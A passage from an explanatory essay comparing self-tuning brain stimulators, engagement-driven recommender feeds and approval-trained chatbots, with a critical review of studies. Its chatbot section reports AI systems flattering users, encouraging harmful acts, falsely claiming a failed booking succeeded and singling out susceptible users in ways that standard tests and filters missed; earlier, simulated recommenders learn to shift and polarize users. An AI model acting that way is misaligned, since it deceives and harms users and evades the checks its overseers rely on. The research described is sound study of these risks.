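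A learning controller would take over that work by trying settings and keeping those that score well. The simplest type is a bandit, named after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. It treats each setting like a slot machine with an unknown average payout, mostly choosing the setting that has scored best so far and occasionally trying another in case it is better. A contextual bandit also uses the current brain signal to choose. Full reinforcement learning also accounts for how stimulation now will affect later brain states, and therefore later scores.

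The controllers of these types that engineers presented in 2025 and 2026 are for Parkinson's disease, and the engineers have tested them mainly in simulation. They typically reward a controller for weakening the beta rhythm without using much current. In simplified form:

reward = −beta power − c × current

The constant c sets how much a milliampere of current must weaken beta to justify its use. Beta is a sensible proxy for movement problems, and a lower current saves the battery. But a simulated brain circuit that produces beta doesn't include mood, sleep or spending habits. Stimulation for Parkinson's made Leentjens's patient manic, and a controller could score very well in simulation with settings that would make a real patient manic too.

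For depression, *Predictive neuromodulation of cingulo-frontal neural dynamics in major depressive disorder* tested a controller that predicts how the brain will respond to the current, but this test was also a simulation.

### Learning from patients' moods

Researchers have already used at least one learning method, Bayesian optimization, to choose stimulation settings for depressed patients. Contacts, amplitudes, frequencies and pulse widths combine into far more settings than anyone could test, so the algorithm fits a model to the results so far, uses it to pick the setting most worth trying next, and updates the model with the outcome. *Adaptive neuromodulation dialogues* compares one version to "trying on glasses", because patients compare each new setting with the previous one. In one depressed patient, scores for depression and suicidal thinking fluctuated during the search, then settled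 at the level of remission about 25 weeks after surgery.

This method comes closer than any device with a gamma or beta threshold to a system that optimizes how a person feels, because its score is the patient's own preference. It would have the influence incentive described earlier if the setting being tested could change what the patient prefers, and Synofzik's patient shows how attractive an excessive setting can be. This is less worrying in practice because the search is slow, which leaves time for side effects to appear, and because clinicians measured the patient's symptoms separately from the comparisons. A more ordinary problem, also raised in the published account, is that patients' needs change over the months, so the best setting may change during the search.

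In November 2026 a team at Zhejiang University in China announced a more automatic system, DeepAxtiv. *我国科研团队利用脑机接口精准治疗难治性抑郁症* (江, 2026) describes three parts: one chooses a target for each patient, another turns the patient's depressive state into measurable brain signals, and the third adjusts the stimulation in response to brain feedback. All six patients in the first trial responded and five went into remission, with effects appearing within one to eight weeks. By comparison, the team says, an average of 54% of patients respond to DBS elsewhere and 41% go into remission, and the treatment takes one to two years to work.

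Chance alone does not explain these results well. If DeepAxtiv worked only as well as the 54% average, the probability that all six patients would respond would be about 2.5% (0.54 to the sixth power). But that calculation assumes that the six patients were like those in other studies and that expectation affected both groups equally. Inside BCI's *Zhejiang University team says its brain implant put five of six patients into remission* (2026) reports that the study had no control group and no published paper. The team's leader also founded the company that will seek approval for the device, with trials planned for 2027.

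Without a paper, it is also unclear whether the third part learns from each patient or follows a rule fixed in advance. Zhang Hongjian, a medical-device researcher in Shanghai interviewed in *治疗难治性抑郁症，浙大脑机接口研究团队有了新突破* (邹, 2026), wants the team to test separately what the targeting, the sensing and the automatic tuning each contribute. If most of the benefit came from better placement of the electrodes, DeepAxtiv would be a success for surgery but would provide little evidence about whether machines can learn to manage mood.

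### When the rhythm falls but the patient isn't well

Suppose an engineer built Voon's proposal as a learning controller and rewarded it for lowering theta, with a small charge for current. The numbers here are invented:

reward = (10 − theta) − 0.5 × current in milliamperes

Two patients have the same theta response. In one, theta has little to do with the depression. In the other, the current relieves depression at a low setting and causes hypomania at a high one.

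| Current | Theta | Reward | First patient | Second patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 10 | 0 | Depressed | Depressed |
| 2 mA | 8 | 1 | Depressed | Well |
| 4 mA | 5 | 3 | Depressed | Elated, sleeping less |
| 6 mA | 3 | 4 | Depressed | Hypomanic |

The controller will learn to use 6 milliamperes for both. It would get a perfect score on its own measure, and its log would record two identical successes.

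Increasing the penalty on current does not help. Two milliamperes scores higher than leaving the device off only if the penalty is below 1 point per milliampere, and higher than 4 milliamperes only if the penalty is above 1.5. No penalty meets both conditions, so the controller will never settle on 2 milliamperes, the only setting that makes the second patient well.

Adding the patients' own ratings to the reward would expose the first failure, since that patient would keep reporting depression, but it could make the second worse if that patient rated hypomania highest. For her, it would be better to reward the controller for holding theta near 8 instead of pushing it as low as possible. But someone would first have to discover that 8 was the right level for her, and they couldn't learn that from the theta recording.

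The example makes the failure look neater than it would be in practice, and nobody has shown that a learning controller has made a patient hypomanic. But the first column of symptoms is realistic. Half of Wang and colleagues' patients did not respond to a treatment that lowered theta on average, and theta did not change with mood from moment to moment.

A real controller could also fail in ways the table leaves out. Signals change between waking and sleep, so a device tuned during the day might respond to ordinary sleep rhythms at night. The controller might also come to favour settings whose artifacts make theta look low even though brain activity hasn't changed.

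A fixed rule can fail in the first way but is less likely to fail in the second. If amygdala gamma had stopped reflecting her symptoms, Scangos's patient might have received useless stimulation, but never more than 300 bursts a day at 1 milliampere. Her device had no way to detect that a stronger current lowered gamma further.

### Stimulation that the patient can't feel

Automatic adjustment may also affect a patient's sense of agency, the feeling of directing one's own actions. A patient who raises the amplitude with a handheld controller knows she did it and can judge what changed. Scangos's patient received up to 300 bursts a day and could not feel them. The researchers intended this so that treatment would not interrupt her life, and it probably did make the device easier to live with. But it also meant that when her mood improved, she could not tell whether the cause was the stimulation,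 something else such as a friend's message, or both.

Voon's team had nine people with Parkinson's disease play a card game for bets while a device monitored theta activity in the subthalamic nucleus. Whenever theta rose well above its resting level, the device delivered one second of stimulation. Fleeting and colleagues report that the patients were more risk-averse with stimulation than without it. This could be a valuable treatment for compulsive gambling. But a person who decided against a bet during stimulation would probably think of the caution as her own.

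Whether this reduces agency depends on what the patient could do before. Severe depression stops people from acting on their intentions, and a device that lifts it may give them more control over their lives, even if they have less control over the current. Fleeting and colleagues describe research in which people with Parkinson's said that DBS had restored personal qualities they valued. Those patients were judging the treatment as a whole, though, not a device that changes its output from minute to minute. The woman in San Francisco had also agreed to the rule her device followed, which stayed the same unless her doctors changed it. A patient with a learning controller agrees to a method for finding rules, and nobody can tell her beforehand which rule it will find.

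### Devices that need no surgery

Every closed-loop system described so far requires surgery, which limits it to people who are very ill. Doctors already treat depression with transcranial magnetic stimulation, in which a coil held against the head sends magnetic pulses into the brain, but the pulses directly affect only regions near the surface. Focused ultrasound can reach deep structures through the skull, and small early studies have reported better mood after sessions. This is much weaker evidence than the implant trials provide, and those trials show how easily promising early results can disappear once a study includes a proper sham group.

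The recording part of the loop may be easier to move outside the skull. In Wang and colleagues' trial, weaker theta in scalp recordings from the forehead also predicted which patients would benefit. The researchers who found the background signal in five patients suggest that it could be monitored non-invasively. A headset that reads mood this way would be far easier to sell to healthy people than an implant, but it would share the weakness of every decoder in this section, because it would have learned what counts as a good mood from people's ratings.

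## Recommender systems that learn from engagement

Only a few depressed patients have a stimulator that adjusts itself, but more than 5 billion people use social media, for an average of over two hours a day, according to *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026). Recommender systems choose much of what these people see, and the systems learn from how people react.

### How a feed ranks posts

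A typical recommender narrows a huge supply of posts to a shortlist, predicts how the user will react to each one, and combines the predictions into a score. The posts with the highest scores go to the top of the feed. In simplified form:

score = a × chance of a like + b × chance of a reply + c × chance of a long view + …

The company chooses the weights a, b and c. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of reaction, including retweeting, replying and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll et al., 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*). TikTok's reportedly predicted how long someone would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment on it. These reactions are called engagement.

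Suppose a like counts for 1 point and a reply for 10. A post with a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.3. A more irritating post, with a 5% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a reply, scores 0.45 and ranks higher, even if most of the replies are complaints.

Engagement is a proxy for what users want. Like a count of lever presses, it shows that people came back or carried on, but not whether they were glad they did. A user may watch videos all evening because the videos are excellent, because each one starts automatically or because the user has nothing better to do.

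Platforms can collect more direct evidence through tools such as surveys and "do not recommend" buttons, but Milli and colleagues note that this evidence is rare. Views and clicks arrive constantly, so platforms still optimize mainly for them.

### Chips and salad

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes a party guest who eats a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping that someone will take it away. The example introduces a model of a user with inconsistent preferences, in which an impulsive "system 1" reacts to the item on the screen and a reflective "system 2" looks ahead and decides whether the session is worth the time.

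After each item, system 1 wants another with probability p, and if it does, the user carries on without thinking. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content. System 2 remains interested after each item with probability q. While that interest lasts, an item is worth v on average, and viewing it costs W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. Once the interest ends, further items are worth nothing to system 2 but still cost W. This gives:

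average items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the items system 2 wanted, and the second covers those the user viewed only because system 1 kept going. If the net benefit would be negative, system 2 stays off the platform. The table uses invented values, with v = 2 and W = 1.

| Feed | p | q | Items viewed | Net benefit |
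|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.90 | 10 | 10 |
| Holds the user's interest for longer | 0 | 0.95 | 20 | 20 |
| More moreish | 0.90 | 0.90 | 19 | 1 |
| More moreish still | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |

A company that tried the second and third feeds would see session length roughly double with either, and could not tell from session length alone that the third had removed nearly all the benefit. With the fourth feed, the user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if only moreishness varies, the level that maximizes viewing leaves the user with no net benefit. In practice, more moreish content may also be more enjoyable. Engagement and benefit then rise together up to a point, after which they diverge.

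The company in this model is trying to benefit its users but fails because it misreads their behaviour. The users' preferences stay the same throughout. A recommender can therefore serve people badly without any incentive to influence them, just by finding a weakness they already have.

In the model, only system 2's judgment counts as what the user really wants. That is debatable, since a person may plan to watch a documentary and be happy to have watched cat videos instead. Kleinberg and colleagues also distinguish moreishness from addiction, in which past use changes how much a person gets from later use or suffers without it.

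In this model, opening the app is better evidence of benefit than a long session, because system 2 decides whether to open it. Real users may not decide so carefully. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song describe a survey in which over 70% of participants often or always checked their phones as soon as they woke up, which looks more like habit than a careful decision.

### What Twitter users thought of their feeds

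Milli and colleagues compared engagement with what people said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm had selected for each user, along with the ten latest tweets from accounts that user followed. The participants rated both sets in random order. The table gives the algorithm's effect in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the ratings normally vary.

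| Rating | Effect of the algorithm |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Anxiety felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Sadness felt by the reader | +0.09 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

Twitter had found in its own experiments that people spend more time on the site with the ranked feed. But they only slightly preferred its tweets, and they liked its political tweets less than those in the unranked feed.

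Twitter's algorithm left readers feeling more of all four emotions, so it seems to have selected for strong feeling rather than better mood. The researchers had expected it to leave readers happier and less angry, because companies test their algorithms on whether users come back.

Milli and colleagues then re-ranked the same tweets by what each person said they wanted. This reduced anger and increased happiness, but partly by removing tweets from the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards those opponents stayed about as common. People's stated wishes are a proxy too, and a company that followed them might please its users while showing them less disagreement.

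The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. They rated each tweet only once, so the audit can't show whether the anger lasted beyond the next tweet.

### Facebook's experiment on emotion

In January 2012, Facebook tested whether the emotions in a person's feed affect the emotions that person expresses. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reports the results for 689,003 people. For a week, one group's feeds left out some friends' posts containing positive words, and another group's left out some containing negative words. Each such post had between a 10% and a 90% chance of being left out, depending on the user. Control groups had a similar share of posts left out at random. Software counted the positive and negative words in people's own posts.

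Hiding positive posts from the feed lowered the share of positive words by 0.1 percentage points, about one word in a thousand, and raised the share of negative words by 0.04 points. Hiding negative posts lowered the share of negative words by 0.07 points and raised the share of positive words by 0.06. The largest of these effects was 0.02 standard deviations. Kramer and his co-authors argue that tiny effects still matter at Facebook's scale, where even the smallest would have meant hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day in early 2013. They are right about the total, but the effect on any one person was still tiny.

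The experiment also measured the words people posted rather than their moods. Someone whose friends all seem gloomy may hold back a cheerful holiday photo out of tact while feeling as cheerful as before.

Hiding posts had a larger effect on how much people wrote. People wrote 3.3% fewer words when positive posts were hidden and 0.3% fewer when negative posts were hidden. A system scored on how much people write would therefore have had a reason to keep showing emotional posts, especially positive ones, whether or not anyone's mood changed.

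The publication caused a dispute over consent. The researchers treated users' acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent. Cornell University, where two of them had worked on the study, decided that its research ethics programme did not apply because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, Verma, the journal's editor-in-chief, accepted that the federal rules on human research did not bind a private company, but was concerned that Facebook might not have fully followed the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting participants opt out.

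A general data policy does not give people the information that valid consent requires, because nobody would learn from it that their feed might become gloomier for a week. But Facebook constantly tests changes to its ranking algorithm to see what people find engaging, and the paper presents this experiment as one of those tests. If the company had never published it, few people would have thought of it as research on human subjects.

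### Paying people to use their phones less

Choosing in advance to restrict one's social media use is better evidence of a self-control problem than regretting that use, because people who regret it might be wrong about what they enjoy. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) tested whether people make this choice. They studied about 2,000 American adults, whose phones recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

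One randomly chosen group got $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. They reduced it by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and in the next three weeks, 12 minutes less. This suggests that use is habit-forming, because using the apps less now makes people use them less later.

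Another group could set daily time limits that they usually couldn't override on the spot. 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept those limits to the end, though nobody paid them to. The group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. On average, participants would have given up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks, which suggests they expected to have trouble stopping when they meant to.

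The researchers put these results into an economic model and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. That is about twice the directly measured effect of the limits, because the model adds the long-run effect of habit. The estimate depends on assumptions about how habits fade. The 2026 brief reports that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

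The participants' wish to cut back fits part of the definition of compulsion, but for most of them the harm was not serious. Allcott and colleagues put the average loss at $4.62 over three weeks. The participants also responded strongly to price, like the rats that cut back on current when each burst took more presses. A person who gives up almost an hour a day for less than $2.50 is behaving very differently from Portenoy's patient.

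The experiment tested whole apps, including messages from friends and ordinary web browsing, so it can't show how much of the problem comes from ranking. It also ran in 2020, early in the pandemic and before short videos filled so many feeds. The participants volunteered, and the survey guided them through setting limits, so simply adding the feature to every phone would probably have a smaller effect.

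### Leaving Facebook and Instagram

If engagement were a good measure of welfare, people should feel worse when they stop using a platform. The largest test of this prediction is *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025). Before the 2020 American election, the researchers recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They paid 27% of each group $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks and the rest $25 to do so for one week. Everyone reported how often they had felt happy, depressed and anxious.

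People who stayed off for longer felt slightly better. The table compares this with other results, although the studies used different questions.

| Intervention | Improvement in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Leaving Facebook | 0.060 |
| Leaving Instagram | 0.041 |
| Leaving social media, average of seven earlier trials | 0.11 |
| Payment for using the phone apps less | 0.09 |
| Self-chosen time limits | 0.04 |
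| Average psychological intervention | 0.27 |

The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they tested, and the effect of time limits was not significant either. Leaving Facebook would move a typical user from the 50th to about the 52nd percentile of emotional state. The earlier trials were much smaller, and their results ranged from 0.02 to 0.47, so the 2025 estimates deserve more weight.

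People who left Facebook spent about three quarters of the freed time on other apps, and people who left Instagram spent all of it there. The study therefore shows that Facebook and Instagram are slightly worse for mood than what people do instead, which is often to look at another recommended feed. It doesn't show whether people who gave up all such feeds would feel much better or would miss them.

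The sample is another limitation. Fewer than 1% of those invited completed the experiment, and the study excluded anyone unwilling to leave the platforms for $25 a week, probably including many of the people most attached to them. Some of the researchers worked for Meta, which owns both platforms, but the academics had final authority over the analysis and Meta could not block publication.

These experiments are strong evidence that time spent on a platform does not measure happiness. People used the platforms every day, and on average they felt no worse without them.

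### Do recommenders learn to change their users?

None of the evidence so far requires a recommender to change anyone's preferences for its own gain. Two simulations show how it could happen.

In the first study, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, 2022) simulated users whose tastes drift towards whatever they expect to see. Users with certain tastes chose more predictably, which made them easier to satisfy. The researchers trained one recommender to maximize the next reaction and another to maximize engagement over the whole interaction. The second moved users strongly towards the predictable tastes, and the first did so to a lesser extent. The table shows how well the chosen items matched the users' tastes at the time and the tastes they started with.

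| Recommender | Score by current tastes | Score by original tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Planning ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Planning ahead, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 |

The second recommender looks best when judged only by current engagement, but its users ended up with almost nothing they would originally have wanted. The penalty largely solved this problem, but it lowered engagement from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call this drop slight, but it is about 30%, which a company might be unwilling to accept.

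In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) simulated a recommender with left-wing, centrist and right-wing news sources. It made 30 recommendations to each user and received a point for every click. In the simulation, showing partisan users an article from the opposing side made them more likely to click on articles from their own side. The recommender had no information about this rule but learned to exploit it. It first inferred which side a user was on, then showed mostly opposing articles that the user rarely clicked, and finally switched to the user's own side to get the extra clicks. It could not polarize centrists, so it showed them what they already liked.

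A much simpler program earned about as much by recommending sources at random for the first third of the time and then sticking with the most successful one. So the learning program adopted the manipulative strategy even though it gained little from it.

The researchers designed both simulations so that the recommender could increase engagement by changing users' tastes. Carroll and colleagues chose their setup so that the recommender would act on this incentive, and Kasirzadeh and Evans call theirs highly abstracted. The simulations confirm that an algorithm can learn this strategy without anyone intending it, but not that real people's tastes are as easy to change as those of the simulated users. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much unwanted influence of this kind happens in practice.

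Field evidence suggests that recommender systems have small effects, at least on political attitudes. Milli and colleagues cite large experiments that changed how Facebook and Instagram ranked posts and found no significant effect on hostility between parties over periods of up to three months. Later studies of YouTube found that many viewers reached extreme videos through subscriptions and links from other sites, although writers had suspected the algorithm of leading them there step by step.

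Those experiments could miss slower effects. If ranking rewards angry posts, people may write more of them, which would change everyone's feed, including the feeds in the control group. The phone experiment did find that use leads to more use later, a change in the person that increases the platform's engagement. But a product can be habit-forming without an algorithm having learned to make it so, as cigarettes are. To show that a recommender had learned to change its users, researchers would need to compare it with one trained as if its choices had no effect on users' tastes. Kasirzadeh and Evans define the problem this way, but the comparison is hard to make outside a simulation.

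### How far the comparison with electrodes holds

An electrode changes the activity of neurons regardless of what the patient thinks, whereas a post has to pass through the senses, and the person can misread it, disagree with it or look away. A post that raises someone's mood usually also gives them a reason to feel better, such as good news from a friend. If Rolls is right that wanting normally depends on reward value, people mostly enjoy the posts they return for.

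The effects differ just as much in size. One extra volt raised the mood of Synofzik's patient from near normal to 10 out of 10 within a single test, whereas six weeks without Facebook changed people's emotional state by a small fraction of its usual variation. Users also tire of repeated content, but rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus showed no sign of satiation.

Boredom offers limited protection, because a recommender can replace a stale joke with something new. Kleinberg and colleagues compare the recommender to a host who can engineer each chip to maximize how much the guest eats. The supply of posts is vast and the system learns which ones suit each person, so a feed can hold someone's attention long after any single post would have lost it.

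Social media also has benefits. The 2026 brief cites estimates that a single platform is worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to its American users, compared with about $20 billion a year lost to self-control problems across social media. Most participants in the phone experiment felt that their smartphones made their lives better, while 19% felt that they made their lives worse. A patient who no longer used a stimulator for therapy would lose little by having it switched off, but someone who leaves Facebook may lose touch with friends.

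A small average effect can hide large effects on a few people. If leaving a platform improved the mood of 5% of users by a full standard deviation and did nothing for the rest, the average improvement would be 0.05 standard deviations, close to what the 2025 study found. For women aged 18 to 24, leaving Instagram improved emotional state by 0.111 standard deviations, although the researchers had not planned that comparison.

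The same study provides some evidence against this reply, since people who used the platforms more than the median did not benefit significantly more from leaving. But this comparison defines heavy use very broadly, as the top half of users. The 13% who lose over 100 minutes a day to self-control problems could be much worse off without noticeably changing the result.

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable for harming the mental health of a young woman, K.G.M., who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. The jury concluded that Meta had designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026). In June a judge refused to overturn the $6 million verdict (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*). Meta appealed in July,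 and YouTube followed within days (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026).

The verdict concerns the design of whole platforms, so it doesn't show that a ranking algorithm caused the harm, let alone that an algorithm had learned to cause it. One woman's case also can't show how many similar cases there are. But the small average effects don't contradict the verdict, because an experiment on adults who agreed to leave a platform for $25 a week provides very little evidence about a child who could not stop using one.

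## Chatbots and companions that learn what people like

A recommender chooses among posts that other people have made, but a chatbot writes each reply in response to what one person has just said. It can console someone late at night, agree with their view of their boss, or ask them to stay longer. Developers train chatbots partly on people's approval, so a chatbot may learn whichever of these behaviors people reward.

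### Training on approval

A chatbot starts as a language model, a program that has learned from a huge collection of writing to predict text. Its developers then train it on examples of good replies. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the next stage, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and training makes responses like the higher-rated ones more likely. The signals cover whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. OpenAI chooses how much weight each signal gets, as Twitter did with likes and replies.

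Many of the human ratings come from paid annotators. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a growing interest in ratings from users, such as a thumbs up. These cost the company nothing and help it tailor replies to each person, but they are easier for a model to exploit. A model usually has no information about the annotator, whereas a user's own messages may reveal that they are lonely or easily influenced.

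Ratings usually cover a short exchange. Someone who asks whether to quit their job and reads that quitting would be brave can give a thumbs up within seconds, months before they know how the decision turned out. Carroll and colleagues pointed out that the reply may also have swayed them by the time they rate it.

In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) showed 34 participants eleven scenarios, each with a manipulative reply and a neutral one. The participants readily spotted sexual role-play and false claims of authority, but often took flattery for normal chatbot politeness. A smaller group accepted or even preferred replies they had recognized as manipulative, because they found them comforting, convenient or entertaining. A model trained on this group's ratings would learn to write more manipulative replies.

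### The flattering version of GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. In response, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

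Among other changes, the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It thinks user feedback probably increased the flattery further, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies.

Before the release, OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The update also did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured flattery. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call". The company had relied partly on users' approval both to train the model and to judge whether the training had worked, so the trial was unlikely to reveal problems with using approval as a measure.

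OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and gave no figures separating the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. The episode also doesn't show that GPT-4o had learned to change its users, because people who already enjoy agreement will reward it without changing.

OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on "short-term feedback" and promises to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. That should reduce flattery that people come to regret. But optimizing over a longer period can also strengthen the incentive to influence users, and someone who depends on a chatbot may report being satisfied with it for years.

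### Training on simulated users

Williams and colleagues tested what a model learns when it is trained only on user approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and had other language models play the users and rate its replies. After each round, they trained it towards replies that got a thumbs up and away from those that got a thumbs down.

| Situation | What the simulated user rewarded | What the model learned |
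|---|---|---|
| A user in a therapy-style chat wants to do something harmful, such as taking drugs | Encouragement | To encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| A user wants to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails | Not hearing about the error | To say the booking had succeeded, or to cast doubt on the trip |
| A user can't decide whether to try something harmful | Later replies, if the user tried it and enjoyed it | To leave out the risks, so that more users tried it |
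| A user asks a political question that reveals their opinion | Agreement | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

These behaviors appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme as training continued. The case of the undecided user best matches the influence incentive, because the model received more reward by changing what that user did. In the therapy chats, the users already wanted to do the harmful thing, so the model only had to agree.

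In a further experiment, only 2% of the therapy users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize them from details of their character and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. To see why, suppose a reply earns 1 point if it suits the user and loses 1 point if it doesn't. Among 100 users, giving everyone sensible advice earns 98 − 2 = 96 points, but singling out the two susceptible users earns 100. If the model can tell users apart, training will push it towards the higher score. The targeting appeared even when the descriptions did not say that the susceptible users were gullible.

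Tests that average over many conversations can easily miss this. A model trained with 2% susceptible users did no worse than the original on standard tests of flattery and toxic language. Adding safety examples, up to three quarters of the training data, improved scores on such tests but did little to stop the harmful encouragement. Williams and colleagues also had a second model filter out harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking task the trained model stopped lying about the ticket and learned to talk users out of travelling, which is harder to detect.

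The experiment used only simulated users, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made them reward bad replies. They concede that the undecided-user case is unrealistic. They argue that only a small minority of real users would need to behave like this, which is plausible because some people in Shi's study preferred manipulative replies. But the experiment can't show how many such users exist, or what would happen at a company that scores accuracy and safety alongside approval, as OpenAI does.

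### Four weeks with a warm or cold chatbot

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test so far of whether people can come to want an AI more while liking it less. The researchers varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its user. The warmer versions joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and showed a personal interest in the user, while the colder ones were formal and impersonal.

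To control the warmth, the researchers used a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that they added to the model's internal activity as it processed the conversation:

steered activity = normal activity + λ × steering vector

They trained the vector on pairs of relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding replies. Setting λ to 1 gave the warmest version and −1 the coldest, with steps at 0.5, 0 and −0.5. λ worked rather like the amplitude setting on a brain stimulator. In simulated tests, user requests to act more like a friend or more like a tool barely changed the behaviour of a chatbot steered by the vector, but easily overrode written instructions.

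In the main experiment, researchers assigned each of 2,028 UK adults to talk to one version of the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They randomly assigned the strength, the topic (personal and emotional matters or UK policy) and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Of the 1,996 people who had at least one session, 91% reached the end.

The study measured liking by asking participants after every conversation to rate how engaging and likeable the chatbot was. It measured wanting by asking them each Friday to rate how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over. The table compares the two warm versions with the two cold ones on a 100-point scale.

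| Outcome | Average difference, warm minus cold | Course over the four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 | Difference fell from 11 to 4 |
| Helpful | +0.2, not significant | Difference stayed about the same |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 | Fell for everyone, faster with warm versions |
| Sadness at parting | +6.0 | Rose for everyone, faster with warm versions |
| Mood just after a conversation | +2.5 | Fell with warm versions |

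The gap in engagement narrowed as people tired of the warm versions and grew to like the cold ones more. The improvement in mood also faded, and after four weeks the warm versions had made no detectable difference to emotional health (depression, anxiety and general wellbeing) or social health (loneliness and contact with others). People who spent the month discussing emotional matters ended up with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed policy.

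Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by whether their own liking and sadness at parting had gone up or down.

| | Sadness at parting rose | Sadness at parting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The researchers see signals of dependency in the 23% who wanted the AI more while liking it less. The largest group, though, came to both like and want it more, as people do with most things they enjoy.

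Warmth explains only a small part of the 23%, so most of the people in this group would probably have shown the same pattern with a cold chatbot. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people given a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, one more would show the pattern, a difference of about 4 percentage points. The estimate rises to one in 11, or about 9 points, when a warm chatbot discussing emotional topics is compared with a cold one discussing policy.

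Sadness at parting may also be a poor measure of wanting. People can be sad when a holiday ends without craving another one. The participants had a fixed schedule and were earning £12 an hour, so they couldn't show stronger wanting by coming back more often. Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when they were about to lose the chatbot, and an ordinary dislike of endings could explain that.

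Two other results partly make up for this. At the end of the month, people who had used a warm version were 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. When the researchers let everyone choose between finishing immediately and staying to say goodbye to the chatbot, 44% stayed, but on average the warm versions did not produce significantly more goodbyes than the cold ones.

Kirk and colleagues consider a more benign explanation, that excitement also fades in good human relationships while attachment deepens. They reply that people in a deepening relationship should feel better understood, but their participants felt less understood over the four weeks. This is a reasonable answer, although four weeks is a short time to judge any relationship.

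People liked the chatbot most, and became most attached to it, at a λ of about 0.5. The warmest version put them off, much as 5 volts was too much for Synofzik's patient. The researchers also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking had been increasing, with the typical 2025 model matching a λ of 0.28. A company that trained on approval would therefore have had a reason to make its chatbot somewhat warmer, but not as warm as possible.

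The evidence on repeated use is weaker than the evidence on warmth. Kirk and colleagues compared people who had talked to the chatbot for a month with a separate group of 1,506 people who had talked to it only once, and found that the odds of staying to say goodbye were about twice as high after a month. But they did not assign people to the two groups at random. The model, Llama-3.1-70B, was also older and far smaller than today's leading models, which may hold people's interest for longer.

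### Guilt and curiosity at goodbye

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai offer friendship or romance with an artificial character, and most of them earn more when people stay longer. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined how these apps respond when a user says goodbye. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four messages with a companion and then say goodbye, 200 times on each of six apps.

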